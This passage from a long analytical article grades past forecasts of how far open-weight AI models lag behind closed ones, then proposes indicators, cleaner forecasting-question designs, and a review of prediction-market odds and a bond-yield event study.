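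Carlini's figure of 24 months fits only if the count starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training according to Wang. The release dates are 16 months apart. Carlini thought the delay had been fairly steady since GPT-2 and asked whether it would change. A forecast that started from 24 months would have been far off within half a year, when R1 came close to matching o1.

The other Manifold question comes from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop. In spring 2026, traders gave a 75% chance that open models would stay at least a year behind until 2030. A year is three times the average lag Epoch AI measured at about the same time. The market has only 16 traders, betting play money, so it is weak evidence of what experts think, and it is not due to close for years.

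The AI 2027 scenario is harder to grade because it gives open models so little attention. Leaving them out implies that they won't matter much, but it doesn't predict a lag that we could check. The post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticises this omission, arguing that the risks from open models are harder to control even if the models lag behind closed ones.

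### The line that reached zero on 3 December 2026

A chart circulating on Twitter showed that open models' lag behind closed ones on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. Dborin, a founder of Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the chart and extended it until the lag reached zero, around 3 December 2026.

He didn't trust the result, so he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. The average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. The lag on coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other benchmarks grew moderately. If coding was the only benchmark on which the lag fell, it would have lowered the average by about 0.75 months, and the other 17 lags must have grown by about 0.8 months each, on average, to keep the overall average flat.

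Dborin concluded that the forecast depends on the measure used. Open models would reach the frontier by Christmas on one index, but on the average of 18 benchmarks they would stay about five months behind and might even be falling further behind.

Raschka happened to publish his figures on the very day the line reached zero. The best open-weight model was 93 days behind.

We can compare three simple forecasts that someone could have made in June. The middle one assumes the lag would stay the same as GLM-5.2's. GLM-5.2 is the latest record-setting model in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses the same index as Dborin's line.

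| Basis in June 2026 | Lag expected on 3 December | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line through one index | 0 | 3.1 months too short |
| No change since GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 0.3 months too long |
| Average of 18 benchmarks | just under 5 months | almost 2 months too long |

This test is imperfect. Raschka used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions. An average over separate benchmarks also measures something different from the lag on a combined index. The result also depends on the date. On 4 November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag was only 64 days, so the no-change forecast would have been 1.3 months too long. But the straight-line forecast was wrong on both dates, and Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored below the best closed model on the Intelligence Index.

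The exact forecast date was never robust. A line through just two points on the same index, the peak gap of 9.8 months in December 2024 and the gap of 3.4 months in June 2026, reaches zero in spring 2027. Extended another year, the line would put open models more than four months ahead, but copying a leader doesn't explain why followers would overtake it on schedule.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

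The failed forecasts mostly assumed that recent developments would continue. Sernau wrote when volunteers were releasing new versions of LLaMA every few days. Wang spoke when GPT-4 had gone unmatched for most of a year. Dborin's line followed nearly two years of shrinking lags on one index.

The errors therefore went in different directions at different times. Sernau's forecast and the straight-line projection were too optimistic about open models, while the forecasts from Wang, the Fortune commentary and Aschenbrenner were too pessimistic. The last three date from the first half of 2024, when the lag behind GPT-4 was near its longest or had only just ended. These are too few cases to show a general bias, especially since bold forecasts are more likely to become well known.

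The forecasters were better at explaining how AI would develop than at predicting the size of the gap. Wang expected large labs to make the big leaps, as OpenAI did with reasoning models. He also said that ideas leave the labs when people change jobs or talk at parties in San Francisco, which is one reason such leads don't last. Sernau made a similar point about researchers leaving Google. But the forecasters misjudged how much this spread of ideas would offset the labs' leaps.

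A new training method widened the gap and then narrowed it within a few months, so a forecast based on the trend would have depended on the month it was made. In July 2024, the best closed model in Epoch AI's results was five percentage points ahead of Llama 3.1 405B on GPQA Diamond. Then o1 beat Microsoft's Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 points on that test and by 29 on a set of hard mathematics problems. In January 2025, by DeepSeek's own figures, R1 cut the gap on GPQA to about four points.

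The recovery was less complete on other tests. On WeirdML, open models still hadn't caught up with the first reasoning models after 11 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* tentatively concluded that the gap was not shrinking. That conclusion has held up fairly well, because *How far behind are open models?*, the 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1.

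Reasoning is the only new training method that has clearly upset the trend since 2023, so we can't say much about how often this happens. Cloutier and colleagues also count the rise of agents in late 2025 as a new era, which would make two changes in under three years. At that rate, anyone forecasting two years ahead should expect at least one.

Several forecasts were too vague to be clearly wrong. Sernau wrote that open models would "eventually" eclipse OpenAI's unless the company changed its stance, but he gave no date. Aschenbrenner expected a few American labs to have a large lead unless they "instantly leak" their secrets, so if the lead fails to appear, his defenders can say that the secrets leaked. Wang never said whether he was measuring the gap in months or in benchmark points.

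Edison does better by stating in advance what would change the grade. One condition is a lag of more than about 18 months for two frontier generations in a row. That would be very hard to meet, since even Llama 3.1 405B took only about 16 months to match GPT-4. Another is evidence that much of open models' performance comes from distillation, followed by closed labs permanently blocking it. The models of 2027 could provide such evidence.

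State of AI's forecast of a return to openness has clear criteria, but its outcome is still open to argument. State of AI will count the forecast as correct if a major frontier lab releases, or commits to releasing, a frontier or near-frontier model and explicitly justifies this by American competitiveness, policy access or national AI strategy. It rules out gpt-oss as too weak. Meta comes close to meeting the criteria. Fortune reports that Mark Zuckerberg emphasised competition with China when he promoted Muse Glimmer in August, and in October Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model. But a sceptic could argue that Muse Spark Open wasn't close enough to the frontier.

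### A simple base rate

Forecasters can start from past lags before considering causes. The five flagship models that Raschka lists were 64, 71, 95, 130 and 175 days behind at release, with a median of 95 days, or about three months. Two to six months is therefore a reasonable first guess for a new flagship on a public index. The 23 record-setting models in *How far behind is open-source AI?* had a wider range, from 2.2 to 9.8 months.

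None of those 23 models took the lead, because a closed model had reached each one's score earlier. That doesn't make the chance zero for the next model. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to handle events that haven't happened yet, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record:

(0 + 1) / (23 + 2) = 4%

Drawing level is easier than taking the lead, and Llama 3.1 405B briefly managed it on the ECI in the summer of 2024.

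This base rate has serious limits. The releases aren't independent, because a few labs made most of them and learned from each other. The scores come mainly from public benchmarks, where open models lag less, and measuring the lag only at release leaves out how much it grows between releases. Most of 2023 is missing because no open model had yet matched even GPT-3.5 Turbo in Cloutier and colleagues' tests, which left no completed lag to record. Every Chinese model in the sample came out before November 2026, when the United States restricted access to chips in foreign data centres.

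## Which measurements and forecasting questions would show the direction

Based on past lags, a first guess is that open-weight models will take two to six months to match a new closed flagship. Forecasters need new measurements to tell whether conditions have since changed. Some measurements track the gap itself, while others track its likely causes, such as chips and money, which may change months before the gap does.

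### Measurements that should move first

The most useful early sign is how much more research compute the leading closed lab has than the leading open developer. The best figures come from stock-market filings, which appear once or twice a year. The latest comparison uses figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, neither of which is now the leading open developer. Moonshot's accounts will become public only if it goes ahead with its listing.

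Estimates for single models are a poor substitute because the ratio between closed and open models depends mostly on which closed model one picks. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. By its more speculative estimates, GPT-5 took 11 times as many and Grok 4 took 86 times as many, although the three models score within three points of each other on the ECI. Epoch AI also has no estimates for newer closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

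Two forecasting questions are about very large training runs. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks who will train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, about twice the estimated total for Grok 4, before June 2027. Metaculus' *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude* asks when the public will be able to download models trained with far more compute than GPT-4. Only seven people had answered it by January 2025. Ten times GPT-4's compute, about 2 × 10²⁶ calculations, is above the limit in China's draft export rules, so a Chinese developer could train such a model and still keep its weights private.

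Funding can be tracked round by round, and the next test is Moonshot's planned listing. State of AI also lists Reflection AI as a company to watch. The American start-up raised $2 billion in October 2025 to build open frontier models, and its first releases will help show whether investors can support that business. Funding can be a misleading measure because export controls may stop a Chinese company from buying chips with the money it raises.

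Licence terms and release delays can change with each flagship model. Epoch AI's table labels each model's accessibility, but the labels are coarse. It lists Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted and its successors K2.5 and K2.6 as unrestricted. Moonshot then tightened the terms for Kimi K3, so a forecast of looser terms based only on those labels would have been wrong.

Another useful measure would be the share of the best closed models that labs withhold from general release, and for how long. Nobody seems to track this regularly. Outsiders usually learn about withheld models, including Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from the labs themselves, so a rising count might only mean that labs are disclosing more.

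One measure is how long it takes an open model to match a new training method, but it updates only when someone invents such a method. The method's effects could show up on new kinds of task before they affect a general index, though observers may disagree about when the method was new and which open model matched it first.

### Measurements of the gap itself

The best figure for the lag on private tests comes from a single study, the comparison of 17 benchmarks, but its code and data are public, so others can repeat it. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to pass a threshold first by luck. Private tests also become less useful as scores approach the maximum. In Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months.

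For long tasks, the main source is the simulated cyberattacks that AISI ran for its July report. The report was AISI's first public analysis of the gap, so there is no established schedule for repeating it. Mozilla's estimate from METR's time horizons uses data from few open models. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, assesses individual models as they come out. It found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro indicated an eight-month lag, according to FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026), an online forecast. Each assessment covers only the model CAISI chose, and a better open model may soon appear.

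Public indices give the most frequent readings of the gap, although Epoch AI's last two readings on the general index were seven months apart. These readings can be skewed if developers tune their models to public tests. A reading for a single day, such as Raschka's, also depends on how recently the last flagship model came out, so an average over several months is more reliable.

### What each forecast implies for the end of 2027

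The thresholds in this table are rough translations of the three arguments into numbers. None of the forecasters set them.

| Indicator | Latest value | If the gap widens | If it stays short or shrinks | If all models converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed lab's research compute, compared with an open developer's | 11 to 22 times (2025) | Over 40 times | May rise, but the lag doesn't follow | May rise, with less and less effect |
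| Open developers' funding | Moonshot valued at about $50 billion | Failed rounds or a postponed listing | Enough to keep training flagships | Less important each year |
| Weights of open flagships | After 12 days at Moonshot, none yet from Alibaba | More developers sell access only | Out within weeks | Out within weeks |
| Closed models kept from general release | Mythos Preview, since April 2026 | More models, for longer | Few, and briefly | Few, because a lead earns little |
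| First open match of a new training method | 4 to 9 months | Over 12 months | Under 9 months | New methods open only small gaps |
| Lag on private tests | 8 to 10 months | Over 12 months | Under 10 months | Any length, but scores nearly equal |
| Lag on long cyber tasks | Just under 7 months | Over 12 months | Under 7 months | Any length, but similar success rates |
| Lag on public indices | 3 to 4 months | May not change | Under 4 months | Any length, but scores nearly equal |
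| Score gap on the ECI | 8 points | Over 12 points | Up to 9 points | Under 3 points |

Lambert forecasts on Interconnects that closed labs will pull ahead, but he also expects open models to keep pace on well-established benchmarks. Only private tests and long tasks, not the public indices, could therefore show whether he is right.

Convergence is the only forecast in which the lag can grow while the score gap shrinks. The ECI is a better test of convergence than a benchmark with a maximum score.

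### How to write a question that resolves cleanly

A forecasting question about the gap can fail even when its subject seems clear. In October 2023, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) posted *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* on the forecasting site Metaculus, covering several future years. Days before 1 January 2025, the forecast for that date was 15%, according to Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, but the answer turned out to be yes. Forecasters could already see nearly every model that might count, so they were probably unsure how the organisers would interpret "frontier". Metaculus later annulled the question for 2026.

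A forecasting question should name an index and its version, since the tests in an index can change. Scoring every model on the same version helps comparison, but it can distort the results for older models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* excluded a small model called Solar Mini because it outscored much stronger models from the same period, such as Llama-2-70B, on version 4.1 of the index.

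The question also has to define "open" and say when a model becomes open. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* does this well. A model counts as open if people can download it, and the delay ends on the first day they can.

A forecasting question should also specify who runs the model. Manifold's *EOY 2025* (2024), a question about coding scores, counts an open-weight model even if the testers reach it through an API. If that version differs substantially from the public weights, the question resolves at 50%. A question about models that people run themselves should specify the hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3 lists 64 or more accelerator chips, which few users have.

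Scores for the same model can also differ, partly because weaker supporting software can lower them. Bayesian, who wrote a Manifold question about the best AI model, couldn't decide whether to use the score from Epoch AI's independent test, which had used weaker software, or the highest score anyone reported. If the answer stayed unclear, Bayesian planned to ask someone uninvolved to guess.

As closed models approach a test's maximum score, the gap in scores can narrow even if open models remain just as many months behind. Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* resolves yes if the gap is at most seven points at the end of 2026. When the question was written, the best closed model scored 59.4% and the best open one 51.1%. If the best closed model reaches 96%, an open model needs only 89% for a yes, no matter how many months behind it is.

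Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5* is one forecasting question that needs stricter criteria. To qualify, an open model only has to win one major benchmark category on any of several leaderboards before the end of 2026. If there were 20 categories and a weaker model had an independent 10% chance of winning each, it would win at least one 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Traders put the chance of a yes at 86% in early 2026, which is little evidence of whether they expected open models to catch up.

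A repaired version, updated to the closed leader of 3 December, could read: "On what date will an open-weight model first score at least 368 on version 1 of the Artificial Analysis Progress Index?" It would need these rules:

- A model counts from the day anyone can download its full weights, whatever the licence.
- Only scores that Artificial Analysis publishes count, whichever host it uses to run the model.
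- A score of exactly 368 is enough.
- If no model gets there by 31 December 2027, the answer is "later".
- If Artificial Analysis rescales or withdraws version 1 first, the organiser cancels the question.

One forecasting question is when an open-weight model will first reach 368, the score of the closed model Claude Fable 5.2. The lag is the time from Claude Fable 5.2's release to that date. Open developers have yet to match that model, so the question is about a future lag. A second question should use a private test, because a developer could reach 368 partly by tuning towards public tests.

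### What forecasters expect

FutureSearch's forecast is about first place on a major index in 2027. Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, has made two related forecasts about Chinese and open models. Most of the other odds come from Manifold. Any of these odds may have changed since the dates shown.

| Question | Forecast | Date of forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
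| Will an open-weight model rank first on at least 25% of days in 2027? | 13% | Mid-2026 | FutureSearch |
| How long will the lag be in 2027? | 9.3 months on average, 50% chance of over 6 | May 2026 | Manifold, 2 traders |
| Will open models stay at least a year behind until 2030? | 75% | April 2026 | Manifold, 16 traders |
| Will there be a frontier open-source model on 1 January 2028? | 30% | December 2024 | Metaculus, 80 forecasters |
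| Will the gap on GPQA Diamond be at most 7 points at the end of 2026? | 49% | October 2025 | Manifold, 8 traders |
| Will a Chinese model score 160 or more on the ECI by March 2027? | 73% | Mid-2026 | Sentinel |
| When will an open model match Mythos? | 15 December 2026 on average | April 2026 | Sentinel |

FutureSearch gives an open-weight model a 35% to 45% chance of reaching first place in 2027. To count, the model must then hold first place for a total of 91 days, with each tied day counting as half. FutureSearch notes that a leading model typically stays on top for only about seven weeks, so one typical lead would not be enough.

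The first step looks reasonable, if a little high. If each record-setting open model has a 4% chance and about seven appear each year, the chance over a year is roughly 25%. But FutureSearch made its forecast when the best open model was nine points behind on the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since come within three points of the leader on a newer version of the index.

Two of the Manifold forecasts contradict each other. On Carlini's question, traders gave a 26% chance of a lag above 12 months in 2027. On the other question, they gave a 75% chance that the lag would stay at a year or more until 2030, a period that includes 2027. With so few traders, neither forecast deserves much weight. The forecast on Carlini's question is much closer to the measured lags, although its average of 9.3 months is still well above recent readings on public indices.

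Sentinel's two forecasts also confused a reader, who asked why one pointed to December 2026 and the other to March 2027. The first gives an average date, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. The second gives the chance of success by a fixed deadline and covers Chinese models whether or not their weights are public. Sentinel replied that Chinese developers would reach this level if current trends continued, but a chip shortage could stop them.

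*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the panel forecasts benchmark scores for both open-source and proprietary models in 2025, 2027 and 2030. Subtracting the open-source forecast from the proprietary one for the same year gives an expected score gap, but not a lag in months.

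The panel's past forecasts are a reason for caution. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems soon after the survey closed. Forecasters can also overestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 88% on the software test SWE-bench Verified, compared with an actual score of 81%. A forecast of the gap between open and closed models may be more accurate than a forecast of either score if forecasters misjudge both by the same amount, but they may not.

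### How bond markets react to new models

Financial markets might reflect what investors expect, and investors have far more at stake than traders on Manifold. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) studied how American bond yields moved around 47 model releases (23 open, 24 closed) from late 2022 to August 2025. In theory, long-term interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to bring either abundance or catastrophe, because both make saving for the future less worthwhile.

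Björkegren followed yields from 15 trading days before each release, in case news leaked, to 15 days after. The model for each day's change in yield is:

Δ*y* = *μ* + Σ *α*ₛ + Σ *β*ₛ + *ε*

Here *μ* is the general trend and *ε* is random variation. For an open release, *α*ₛ is the effect on day *s* of its window, and *β*ₛ is the same for a closed release. The sums cover every release whose window includes that day. Adding up the daily effects gives these total changes, in hundredths of a percentage point:

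| 30-year bond | After closed releases | After open releases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury | −13 to −18 | +11 to +15 | 27 to 30 |
| Inflation-protected Treasury | −7 to −10 | +7 to +9 | 15 to 18 |

Across all 47 releases, the two effects roughly cancel out. The difference between open and closed releases remained when Björkegren used shorter and longer windows, and no single release produced it. The evidence is fairly strong for the fall after closed releases but weaker for the rise after open releases, which in some tests was hard to distinguish from the general trend.

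The sample is small and the windows overlap. Forty-seven windows of 31 trading days add up to 1,457 days, but the study covers only about 700, so an average day falls within about two windows. The method assumes that overlapping effects add together and that labs don't choose release dates that coincide with other news affecting bonds. The study also leaves out Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax.

The results provide almost no evidence about whether the capability gap will close. If investors were responding to the gap, an open model close to the frontier should move yields differently from one far behind, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference by a model's score or its distance from the frontier. Yields could have risen after open releases for other reasons, such as more companies wanting to borrow money to build on those models. Once closed labs trade publicly, their share prices would be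 a more direct signal, though those prices would still reflect expected profits more than capability.
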